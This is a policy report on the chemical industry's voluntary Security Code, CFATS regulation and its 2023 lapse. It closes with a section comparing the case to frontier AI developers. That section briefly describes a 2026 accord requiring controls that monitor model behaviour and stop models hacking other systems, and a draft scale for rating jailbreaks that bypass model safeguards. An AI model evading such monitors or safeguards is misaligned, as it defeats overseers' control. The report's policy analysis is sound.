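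| Follow security rules, without verification | Chlorine Institute; National Paint and Coatings Association | Most of the Chlorine Institute members' sites; about 50 paint factories |
| Consider recommended security practices | Fertilizer Institute; Institute of Makers of Explosives | Not stated for fertilizer; 23 for explosives |
| Nothing, but guidance or tools on offer | Compressed Gas Association; International Institute of Ammonia Refrigeration; American Forest & Paper Association; National Petrochemical and Refiners Association | 80 to 90 for paper; unknown for the others |
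| Nothing, but security news at meetings | Chemical Producers and Distributors Association; Adhesive and Sealant Council; Society of the Plastics Industry | Most of about 250 adhesives sites; not stated for the others |

The strictest rules did not apply to many of the sites that held hazardous chemicals. Farming and farm supply accounted for the largest share of the processes on EPA's register, but the Fertilizer Institute only recommended its code. Like ACC's code, it ranked sites into tiers and set dates for assessments. Five CropLife members together owned 1,100 farm depots, most of which held enough ammonia to be RMP facilities, so these five companies may have had nearly as many RMP facilities as all of ACC's members combined. About 2,000 RMP facilities used ammonia for refrigeration, and the ammonia institute could not tell GAO how many belonged to its members.

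Voluntary tools still reached many farm sites. A group of agricultural associations built a web-based vulnerability assessment, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) approved. By the time of GAO's 2006 report, about 2,000 retail facilities had used it, as many sites as ACC's members had assessed, but depots that used the tool did not have to fix anything. Inspectors in the stewardship scheme that CropLife helped to create had also made about 2,000 visits by April 2005. They found a security plan on file at 98 percent of the sites but did not check whether the depots had carried out the plans.

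The Chlorine Institute had the opposite problem to ACC. Its members accounted for 98 percent of chlorine production capacity in the United States and Canada, but it did not require anyone to check that they kept their commitments. As a condition of membership, executives had to sign an agreement to meet nine safety and security requirements, including following Responsible Care, NACD's process or another industry security programme.

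An association's compulsory code did not always cover security. The American Forest & Paper Association had required members to follow a forestry code since the 1990s, but in 2006 it had no specific security requirements.

### Documented and inferred reasons for staying out

Nobody appears to have surveyed the firms that stayed outside the code. GAO talked to 20 companies, all members of trade associations. The adhesives, ammonia refrigeration and paint associations could not find a member willing to speak. The evidence about motives therefore comes mostly from association officials, and some reasons are inferred from the kinds of firms that stayed out.

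ACC was an association of large manufacturers, and many of the organizations that used or stored chemicals for other work had associations of their own. Nash's research helps explain why most of those associations had no comparable code. She found only about seven environmental codes among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, mostly in industries with a few very large firms and a poor public image. Chemical distributors were an exception. They adopted a code because their suppliers pushed them to, which supports her argument about business pressure.

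Some companies are documented as having left ACC over cost. There is no direct evidence that cost stopped firms that had never joined, though officials of the paper and paint associations told GAO that small companies might struggle to pay for security, and other associations said that firms with tight profit margins wanted to be sure the benefits justified the money. The size of a typical distributor also makes cost a plausible reason. Gibson described a typical NACD member in 2018 as having three facilities, 26 employees and $26 million in annual sales. An assessment team of five to eight people, the size one large company used, would have taken about a fifth to a third of the staff. At the ACC members' average of $1 million per facility, securing the three sites would have cost $3 million, more than a tenth of a year's sales. The real cost would probably have been lower, because a warehouse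 needs less protection than a chemical complex.

Distribution sites also lacked a suitable assessment method. One association complained to GAO that no existing tool covered facilities that package and distribute chemicals, and it wanted DHS to develop or approve one. GAO did not name the association, but the description fits NACD, which later wrote its own method. The code allowed any method that CCPS found equivalent, and SOCMA and the farm suppliers produced theirs. The lack of a tool therefore explains delay better than it explains a lasting refusal to take part.

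Many users of chemicals probably did not see themselves as chemical companies, since a meat plant with an ammonia cooling system, for example, sells food. The government also grouped these firms by the business they were in. Refineries dealt with Washington through an oil and gas council, the ammonia institute also sat on one for agriculture, and waterworks had a separate arrangement. Some of these sectors already had federal security rules, so their members had less reason to adopt ACC's code as well. For example, the law required larger drinking water systems to assess their vulnerabilities and send the results to EPA, and the Justice Department regulated explosives makers.

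Other firms belonged to no association at all. GAO documented that such companies existed but not how many. They were the hardest to reach because DHS relied on the associations to pass on its messages. Barmasse doubted that they mattered much, telling the senators that any firms unwilling or unable to secure their sites were mainly small users of chemicals and unlikely to attract terrorists. He gave no figures, and EPA's remark that users held the largest quantities of the most dangerous chemicals casts doubt on his claim. Some firms may also have preferred to let others pay to protect the industry's reputation, a motive that association officials had little reason to report.

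### ACC's attempts to reach outsiders

The American Chemistry Council (ACC) had run a partner programme since 1993 for companies that served its members. According to the ACC's web page *Responsible Care*, a partner's chief executive had to commit the company to the Security Code within a fixed time and to annual public reports on its performance. Partners also had to obtain independent certification. The ACC now lists partners in road haulage, rail, shipping, terminals, warehousing and distribution.

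Almost 90 companies had joined the programme by 2003, mostly carriers. Some were railways, which mattered because a tank car of chlorine can be as dangerous on a siding as inside a plant. But the programme did little for the fixed sites on EPA's register. It was also voluntary, so it reached only firms that wanted to join or whose customers pressed them to.

The Security Code also covered suppliers, customers and transport, so ACC could reach further through its members' business relationships. Members had to assess the weak points in their distribution chains and act on them. Martin Durbin, ACC's managing director for security, told the Senate that ACC had issued detailed guidance on distribution chains in autumn 2002, and that members that also belonged to the Chlorine Institute had worked with the railways on a plan to protect chlorine rail cars (Durbin, 2005, *Chemical Facility Security*).

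Some evidence suggests that pressure from trading partners works. Howard and colleagues (2000), as summarised by Nash, conducted interviews at 16 mid-sized Responsible Care companies and found that all 16 had begun to audit their carriers' safety practices. A handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. Nash suggests that codes may be most effective when large, well-known firms enforce them on their trading partners, because these firms can simply take their business elsewhere.

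A manufacturer can drop a careless haulier more easily than a careless customer, because it can hire another haulier, but refusing a customer means losing a sale that a competitor outside ACC may take. GAO's example of an improvement under this part of the code was closer screening of transport companies. GAO reported no case of a member making a customer assess its own site.

The widest channel was the Chemical Sector Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passed on warnings about threats. ACC and the FBI set it up within seven months of the attacks, and ACC ran it for free through its emergency hotline. Any company that made, stored, carried, sold or delivered chemicals could join. GAO reported in 2006 that it had almost 600 participants from more than 430 companies. ACC had 135 members, so at least 295 of those companies were not members.

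The centre sent participants daily intelligence reports and occasional alerts. Two associations told GAO that it had not been very useful because its information was too broad or already known. Durbin said that companies could also use it to report incidents to DHS, but GAO found six months later that technical problems had ended this function. The centre imposed no duties, so companies did not have to act on its warnings.

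Durbin, speaking for ACC, told the senators that many non-members had probably taken steps like those of ACC's members. But he cited an estimate by a DHS official, Robert Stephan, that about 20 percent of high-risk facilities had not done so. If Stephan meant the 3,400 sites on the department's list, that would be about 680. The estimate was rough, since DHS had no count of the facilities in voluntary programmes. Durbin asked for a federal law that would cover every high-risk site. NACD made the same request two weeks later, calling federal legislation "the only way" to get adequate security at companies that followed no recognized programme (Bulk Transporter, *NACD recommends security policy*, 2005).

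## What statistical studies show about Responsible Care

Economists and management scholars have compared ACC's members with other chemical firms on pollution and accidents. These comparisons test the idea behind the Security Code, that an association can improve conduct at its members' plants by making a code a condition of membership. They are only indirect evidence about the Security Code itself, because none of them measures how well a plant would withstand an attack.

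### Shared reputation and free riders

Chemical firms created Responsible Care because they share a reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that failing to self-regulate therefore often hurts the whole industry.

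Suppose a safety measure costs a firm $1 million and saves the industry $3 million in expected damage to its reputation. A firm that bears 10 percent of that damage would save only $300,000, so it would lose $700,000 by acting alone, although the industry as a whole would be $2 million better off. A firm that bears 40 percent would save $1.2 million, so it would pay for the measure even if nobody else did. King and Lenox use similar reasoning to explain why a company like DuPont would support Responsible Care while others contributed little.

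A free rider is a firm that enjoys a shared benefit without contributing its share. Some free riders stay outside the association because, as Nash notes, firms can profit from its lobbying without joining. Others join but skip the work, which economists call moral hazard. A careless firm may have the most to gain from joining, because membership makes it look like its careful competitors and helps it argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice. If enough careless firms join for this reason, the association's members perform worse on average than the industry as a whole, a problem known as adverse selection.

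Penalties are the usual remedy for free riding. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, argues that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the minority of free riders to comply. Other scholars think a code can work without penalties, because members teach each other better methods and executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers. If they are right, members should improve faster than similar firms outside the program.

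### Pollution before outside certification

King and Lenox tested these predictions with 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxic Release Inventory, EPA's annual record of toxic emissions from manufacturing plants. They matched the data with employment figures for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that ran about a third of the plants.

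To compare plants fairly, they had to allow for the toxicity of each chemical and the size of each plant:

1. They weighted each chemical by the inverse of the amount that triggers emergency reporting after a spill. The amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated the emissions expected from a plant of a given size (E*).
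3. They subtracted this from the plant's actual emissions (E) and put the difference on a standard scale. A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants.
4. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight.

Members in 1990 were dirtier than similar firms and worked in dirtier branches of the industry. This is weak evidence of adverse selection, because the association dated back to 1872 and had imposed Responsible Care on its existing members only a few months earlier, so most had probably joined for other reasons. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test. Dirtier firms were more likely to join in those years but also more likely to leave, and King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty firms were rushing in or that clean ones were fleeing.

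Members also improved more slowly. On the standard scale, their yearly improvement was 0.045 smaller than non-members', which over six years would add up to about a third of the typical spread between firms. King and Lenox compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' fell only about 2 points faster. They suggest that non-members may have sped up more because the programme drew public attention to the firms outside it.

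When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the estimate still pointed to slower improvement, but it could have been due to chance. It relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The evidence against any large benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that Responsible Care made things worse.

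In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join Responsible Care. Firms that join may differ from others in unrecorded ways that may also affect pollution. The economists therefore looked for factors that would affect a firm's decision to join but not pollution at the plant they were studying. One was conditions at the firm's other plants. For example, if local politics forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less, but this should not directly change emissions at its Louisiana plant. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, although the economists ran statistical checks for such problems.

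Their sample covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants did not reduce pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would have been without membership. In the later published version, which covered 3,278 plants, the two economists estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, about four times the average yearly decline at all plants.

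These estimates depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants and by 2.6 percent a year at other plants, so a simple comparison would have favoured Responsible Care. King and Lenox's study and this one both found no clear benefit, but neither established how much harm there was, if any.

When the *Duke Chronicle* reported the earlier findings in October 2002 (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*), defenders of the programme replied that it had changed, pointing to the new management system and "a new mandatory security program with third-party verification". The reply had some merit, since all the data predated the Security Code.

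### Accidents before outside certification

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted 304 work accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members may have run more dangerous plants, so the economists again looked for a factor that affected membership without directly affecting accidents. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required firms to control these pollutants, so heavy emitters could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. Better controls, such as a filter that removes 99 percent of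 a pollutant from exhaust gas instead of 80 percent, should not themselves prevent falls or explosions.

From this they estimated how many accidents members' plants would have had without the programme:

| Type of accident | Without the programme, per 100 plants a year | With the programme | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 (69%) |
| Process safety accidents, such as leaks and explosions, and those linked to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 (86%) |
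| Fatal | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (could be chance) |

The estimates in the table cannot all be right. The first row includes the accidents in the second, so plants could not have had 6.70 of those and only 4.31 accidents overall. The first two reductions were significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. It is plausible that Responsible Care reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

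Later data weaken the finding further. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the benefit may have been limited to the early years and the first firms to take part, or that the rest of the industry caught up. The original estimate may also have been too high.

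### Pollution and accidents after certification began

ACC made outside certification of management systems compulsory from 2005, which allowed economists to compare members with non-members before and after the change. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at members' plants) − (change at other plants)

If accidents fell from 1.0 to 0.7 per 100 plants a year at members' plants and from 0.8 to 0.5 elsewhere, the estimated effect of certification would be zero. Both groups would have improved by 0.3, probably because of something else, such as better technology.

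*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically detectable effect of certification, a result that held under several sets of assumptions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect of certification on the frequency or severity of accidents.

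Li and colleagues could have missed a real but moderate improvement in accidents. The 2014 version of their study covered only 150 accidents over 16 years, about 55 of them at members' plants. With three or four a year at those plants, one unusually bad or good year could change the result.

King is more positive about the programme's later history. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he recalls a federal report that said his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The studies of emissions and accidents after 2005 give that claim little support. King also writes that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. Certification provided checks, but ACC's final sanction was still expulsion.

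The nuclear industry had a stronger sanction. King and Lenox describe how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Chemical companies had no such security regulator when ACC adopted its code.

The studies of certification cannot separate its effects from those of the Security Code. The code's final deadline fell in June 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so an improvement caused by the code could look like an effect of certification. Members had also done much of the work before 2005, during the studies' "before" period.

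Li and colleagues had membership lists up to 2001 and from 2005 on, but ACC refused repeated requests for the lists in between. They assumed that firms on both lists had stayed members throughout, and they excluded later data for firms that had left. To study the code, researchers would need to know which firms it bound between 2002 and 2004 and whether the firms that left had been behind on security.

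### Why accidents are the closer comparison

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between their two results to the costs and benefits of each improvement for a company. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying closer attention, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and a company might gain nothing by cutting toxic emissions that were unregulated. Responsible Care had tools for directing managers' attention, such as reports that chief executives had to sign and regional meetings where they pressed each other to comply, but it had no money to pay for equipment.

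Differences in method may also explain part of the gap, since the two studies made different assumptions about why firms joined. But the economic explanation is useful for judging security, which resembles accident prevention in some ways and pollution control in others. The Security Code called for training, drills, reports of suspicious events and regular reviews, which mostly require attention. Fences, guards and safer processes cost more, and a company that is never attacked may see no return on them.

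Accidents are still the better comparison, because a successful attack and a serious accident can both cause a toxic release, and preventing either depends on finding weak points beforehand. But unlike accidents, attacks are deliberate, and attackers look for the least protected part of a plant. Plants can also learn from accidents, which happened at members' plants about nine times a year in the early study, while attacks were too rare for plants to learn much from them.

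The same rarity makes it almost impossible to measure security by counting attacks. If each of ACC's 1,000 or so RMP facilities had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked in a year, the expected total over five years would be 0.5 attacks. If the code halved the risk, the expected total would be 0.25, and the most likely result in both cases would be no attacks. Even if the risk were ten times higher, researchers would expect five attacks without the code and two or three with it, too few for a reliable comparison.

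Reputation may discipline firms less on security than on safety or pollution. King and Lenox argue that a careless member can hide behind the association's good name only while outsiders cannot judge its performance. Outsiders had public emissions data for pollution, but a plant's weak points were confidential, for good reason, and a poorly guarded plant could go for years without an incident. Its neighbours, customers and competitors would have had little reason to treat it differently from a well-guarded one.

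However, an attack on a single plant could damage the whole industry, as the Bhopal accident had, and could lead Congress to impose strict rules on every company. The safety measure in the earlier example saved the industry $3 million in expected damage. If a security measure saved it $30 million for the same $1 million cost, a firm that bore 10 percent of the damage would avoid $3 million in expected damage and have good reason to pay for the measure. This risk also gives the largest companies a reason to press others to improve, which may help explain why ACC adopted its code so quickly.

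This argument works best for large firms. A company that bore 1 percent of the damage would gain only $300,000 from the same measure and would still lose money on it. Small firms could also stay outside ACC, and its members could then put pressure on them only as their customers or suppliers. The expected damage also depends on how likely an attack seems. A 2002 ACC staff paper described that risk as very low, and a manager who agreed would have seen less reason to spend money on prevention.

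## The code under federal regulation and after it lapsed

Until 2007, the Security Code of the American Chemistry Council (ACC) was the main security programme for ACC members' plants. From 2007 to July 2023, it ran alongside federal rules for high-risk chemical sites. Since then, it has again had no federal counterpart at most plants.

### Calls for a federal law

In 2002 the officials in charge of homeland security and EPA said that voluntary efforts alone were not enough. ACC also wanted a law. ISHN reported that after GAO's first report in March 2003, ACC urged Congress to set up a national programme to ensure that chemical facilities assessed their vulnerabilities and fixed the faults they found. ACC's members already had to do both, so such a law would have cost them little extra and imposed the same work on competitors outside the association.

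The industry's support generally did not extend to a duty to switch to safer chemicals or processes, which most of the industry officials GAO contacted in 2006 opposed. Environmental groups and process safety experts wanted a law to include this duty, or at least wanted it considered. DHS also had doubts about such a duty, arguing that safer technologies tend to shift risks rather than eliminate them. Later that year Congress ordered security rules for high-risk chemical sites, and in 2007 DHS set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS).

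### What the code contributed to regulation

The code's clearest link to federal law was through the port security law of 2002, which required some waterfront sites to assess their vulnerabilities, write security plans and carry them out. The Coast Guard accepted the code as an alternative programme, so ACC members could meet the law's requirements at their roughly 270 port sites by following it. Companies could no longer escape their security duties at those sites by leaving ACC.

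CFATS followed a sequence similar to the code's. It sorted high-risk sites into tiers, and their owners then assessed vulnerabilities, planned security measures and installed them. ACC's members said they had already worked through similar steps, which suggested that the sequence was practical. CFATS also let sites use alternative security programmes.

It is harder to say how much DHS took from ACC, because DHS had other models. The code's own assessment methods came from elsewhere, one of them from a federal laboratory, and Congress had already given larger drinking water systems a similar duty.

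### Who was covered and who judged the result

CFATS applied to owners whether or not they belonged to an association. It listed more than 300 chemicals that attackers could release, steal or sabotage, and sites had to report any they held above set amounts. DHS then decided which sites were high-risk, mainly from the quantity and concentration of the chemicals. In 2023 about 3,200 sites were high-risk, or 7 percent of the roughly 45,000 facilities that DHS estimated made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, according to GAO's report of September 2026.

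They included many kinds of business that had stayed outside ACC's code. Senator Gary Peters listed distribution, farming, food production and paint among the industries involved in a floor speech published by Vote Smart, and put the total at about 3,300 sites (Peters 2023).

| | Security Code as adopted in 2002 | CFATS |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Members of the association | Owners of sites that DHS rated high-risk |
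| Number of sites | About 2,000 | About 3,200 in 2023 |
| Who ranked the sites | The company | DHS |
| Required level of security | Measures in proportion to the risks, as the company judged them | 18 performance standards |
| Who judged whether the plan was adequate | The company | DHS |
| Outside checks on site | One, by a verifier whom the company chose | Federal inspections, due every two years |
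| Penalties | Pressure from ACC and, at the extreme, expulsion | Orders to correct faults, fines and, at the extreme, an order to stop operating |

The 18 performance standards in CFATS each set a result and left companies to choose how to reach it, but an outsider still judged each company's plan. The standards covered subjects such as the perimeter, access to the site, background checks and computer security. ACC later praised CFATS for letting companies tailor their security to their needs.

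At the hypothetical chlorine plant with an open rail siding, DHS would have received the assessment and the security plan. An official could have asked why neither mentioned the rail cars, but might also have missed the omission.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that ran CFATS in its later years, carried out about 160 inspections a month. More than a third found security gaps, according to the agency's account in HSToday's *CFATS Expiration*. CISA was arguing for the programme's return, and it did not say how serious the gaps were. But they appeared even at sites that expected a federal inspector about every two years, so a plant that had passed ACC's single check in 2004 could easily have developed similar gaps afterwards.

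CISA also claimed that CFATS had improved security at high-risk sites by nearly 60 percent on average. ACC attributed a 60 percent figure to DHS, but described it as an increase in the number of security measures. A site that goes from ten measures to sixteen has 60 percent more of them, but its chance of stopping an attacker may have changed by much more or much less.

Several kinds of site were exempt from CFATS:

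- port facilities under the 2002 port security law
- public water systems
- wastewater treatment works
- facilities that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy owned or operated

The exemptions for water were large, since water supply and wastewater treatment had accounted for 18 percent of the processes on EPA's register. In 2006 GAO counted 1,928 drinking water systems on the register that had to assess their vulnerabilities under a separate law. But a wastewater plant such as Blue Plains fell outside both CFATS and ACC's code.

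### Speed against coverage

ACC acted much faster than the government. Its code required members' most urgent sites to finish their assessments by 31 December 2002 and set the last installation deadline at the end of 2004. The federal rules came out more than two years later, and sites then had to work through their requirements.

Some parts of CFATS took far longer. One standard required companies to check whether people with access to sensitive areas had terrorist ties. CISA's programme for checking names against the government's watchlist started only in December 2015, at the highest-risk sites, and was extended to all CFATS sites from July 2019. CFATS also depended on annual spending bills for eight years, which made it hard for DHS to keep staff and plan ahead, as a committee member explained at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2019).

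The case for the code is therefore strongest from 2002 to 2007, when members had deadlines and most other chemical companies had no comparable federal duty. Even then, most of the sites that DHS considered most hazardous depended on other programmes or their owners' efforts.

The code would have been less valuable if it had delayed the law. Members of Congress introduced chemical security bills in every Congress from 2001 to 2005, but none passed, and a visible industry programme may have made the problem seem less urgent. In 2001, before it had a code, ACC urged senators to wait. By 2003 it was asking for a law, which makes it less likely that ACC was deliberately delaying one after that date. There is no direct evidence on whether the code reduced the pressure on Congress.

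### The lapse of July 2023

CFATS depended on a law that Congress had to renew, and its authority expired at the end of 27 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, Axios reported in *So long CFATS for now* (2023). He wanted the Senate to adopt a system for identifying programmes that duplicate existing ones.

Paul also argued that companies had protected their plants before the government stepped in because they had to insure them, according to ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024). Insurance does give owners a reason to protect their plants, but their policies may cover only part of the harm to neighbours, and insurers can reward good security only if they can recognize it. One company told ACC that inspections by private security firms "do not carry the same weight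 with insurance companies" as DHS inspections.

Since the lapse, companies have not had to report their chemicals, follow a federal security plan or let CFATS inspectors in. CISA told GAO that past inspections had found unmonitored intrusion alarms, poor control of mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks. The owners of high-risk sites now decide for themselves how much security they need, as ACC's members did under the code before 2007.

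Officials and companies considered the end of terrorist vetting the most serious loss. About 500,000 people had been checked, and 13 of them were on the watchlist, though being on the list does not mean that a person was planning to attack a plant. An industry association cannot replace this vetting through its code because only the government has access to the watchlist. In 2026 GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

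The government's voluntary help has also shrunk. CISA's ChemLock programme offers free advice, training and security assessments. The number of active CISA staff who worked directly on the chemical sector fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and most of ChemLock's on-site assessments stopped. The administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have ended ChemLock, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment FY 2026 CISA Budget* (2026). DHS still listed it among its services in August 2026.

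CFATS was still lapsed when GAO issued its report in September 2026. Attempts to revive it included a 2024 House amendment by Andrew Garbarino that set aside $70 million for the programme. Garbarino now chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, which requested GAO's report. Paul chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which handles bills to renew CFATS.

The lapse could have provided a good test of ACC's code, because members' sites still had the code after July 2023 while many other sites had no compulsory security programme. If security had declined at those other sites and held steady at members' sites, the code would probably have been part of the reason. But CISA can no longer inspect the sites, and by June 2026 it had not assessed the effects of the lapse. GAO asked for the old inspection data, but CISA no longer kept them in a form that GAO could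 readily review, and GAO judged them unreliable.

### ACC's survey of its members

The American Chemistry Council surveyed its members in January 2024 and published the results in *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* (2024). Of the 79 companies that took part, 62 had sites that had been under CFATS. They had 355 such sites, about 11 percent of all those CFATS had covered.

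| Statement | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Support renewal of CFATS | 96% |
| Found DHS audits and inspections helpful for their security plans | 92% |
| Fear that a longer lapse will hinder security at US chemical facilities | 85% |
| Consider access to the terrorist watchlist important to security at their CFATS sites | 75% |
| Have no adequate alternative way to vet staff | 56% |
| Would not support separate state programmes if CFATS stayed lapsed | 56% |

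ACC was campaigning for renewal at the time. Two months earlier it had paid for an article, *Congress must act on chemical security before terrorists do* (2023), and the survey report ends with an appeal to Congress. ACC published neither the full questionnaire nor a response rate. It had more than 190 member companies in 2023, according to Quartz's *The US government is eager to restore powers*, so if it invited them all, at most about 42 percent replied. Companies that cared about CFATS may have been more likely to answer.

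The companies' support for CFATS is still informative, because they had experienced federal inspections and could have welcomed the end of them. Some of it may reflect self-interest, since CFATS also bound their competitors and many companies preferred one federal programme to a different one in each state.

The more important question for the code is whether members kept up their security once the federal rules ended. ACC reported that companies expected to consider changes to their security measures, spending plans and stocks of dangerous chemicals as the lapse went on, but it did not say how many, or whether they meant to do more or less. The published survey results also don't mention the Security Code, although it still applied to these companies. Separately, the chemical distributor Brenntag said it would keep its security plans, but Quartz also reported concern that firms under financial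 pressure might not.

The 79 companies in the survey had an average of about 4.5 sites under CFATS. If all 190 ACC companies had the same average, they would have had about 850, or 27 percent of the 3,200 sites that lost federal regulation in 2023. On that estimate, more than two thirds of those sites were not covered by ACC's code.

### The code today

ACC's code has outlasted CFATS and remains compulsory for ACC's regular members and Responsible Care partners. In 2021 the board revised the code, reducing the thirteen practices to ten and giving more weight to computer security and its links with physical security. Companies must still assess their vulnerabilities with approved methods and make improvements on a fixed timetable.

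The 2002 code made third-party verification a separate duty, but the revised code makes it one of several options. The new practice, as summarized in the American Chemistry Council's *Security Code* (2024), calls for "verification of systems effectiveness, through testing, auditing, third-party review, or other means", so a company could apparently satisfy it with its own tests. The practice is more demanding in one respect, because a company has to check that its security measures work, in addition to checking that they exist. Outside auditors still examine members' management systems every three years.

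ACC also reports that DHS recognizes the code under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits lawsuits after terrorist attacks. The law covers products and services that DHS has approved as anti-terrorism technologies, which can include security programmes. If DHS declares an attack to be an act of terrorism, the law caps the seller's liability for the approved technology and rules out punitive damages. People who were harmed can sue only the seller over that technology, which also protects the technology's users.

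DHS's recognition of the programme should give member companies some protection from claims that their use of the code failed to prevent an attack. It would not necessarily block other claims, such as that a company failed to follow the code. The protection gives companies a reason to join ACC and stay, which a voluntary code needs. By reducing the fear of lawsuits, it may also give them less reason to do more than the code requires. The recognition does not certify that any particular plant is secure.

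It is unclear whether the code's SAFETY Act recognition extends to the 2021 version. The American Chemistry Council presents the recognition as current in its fact sheet, but states on its website that the deadline for the updated code may change "pending SAFETY Act approval".

According to the fact sheet, members spent more than $2 billion on security in 2023, as much as ACC had estimated they spent from the attacks to January 2006. The fact sheet does not give the number or share of sites that have completed an assessment or passed an outside check, figures that ACC gave GAO in the code's first years.

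## What the case shows about securing frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. In the United States, these companies are now in much the same position as the chemical industry was between 2002 and 2007. The federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises, and some of the companies are asking for stricter rules while they write their own.

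### Rules and promises at the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now prefers to artificial intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the one-page text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

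1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep the models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

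The accord has no legal force. It contains no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising the companies, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes. It also does not name the auditors or specify what they should test. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other".

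CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines, which came from a meeting between officials and the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it would introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then, a weaker commitment. None of these deadlines is for a finished audit.

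The government also tests some models itself. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, announced agreements to evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of 2 June then told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for such arrangements by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

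The companies have two bodies of their own, one still being planned. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the Forum's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then. At the December meeting the signatories agreed to coordinate work on the accord through the Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Microsoft, a Forum founder, did not sign the accord, and the signatories Meta, Nvidia and xAI were not founders.

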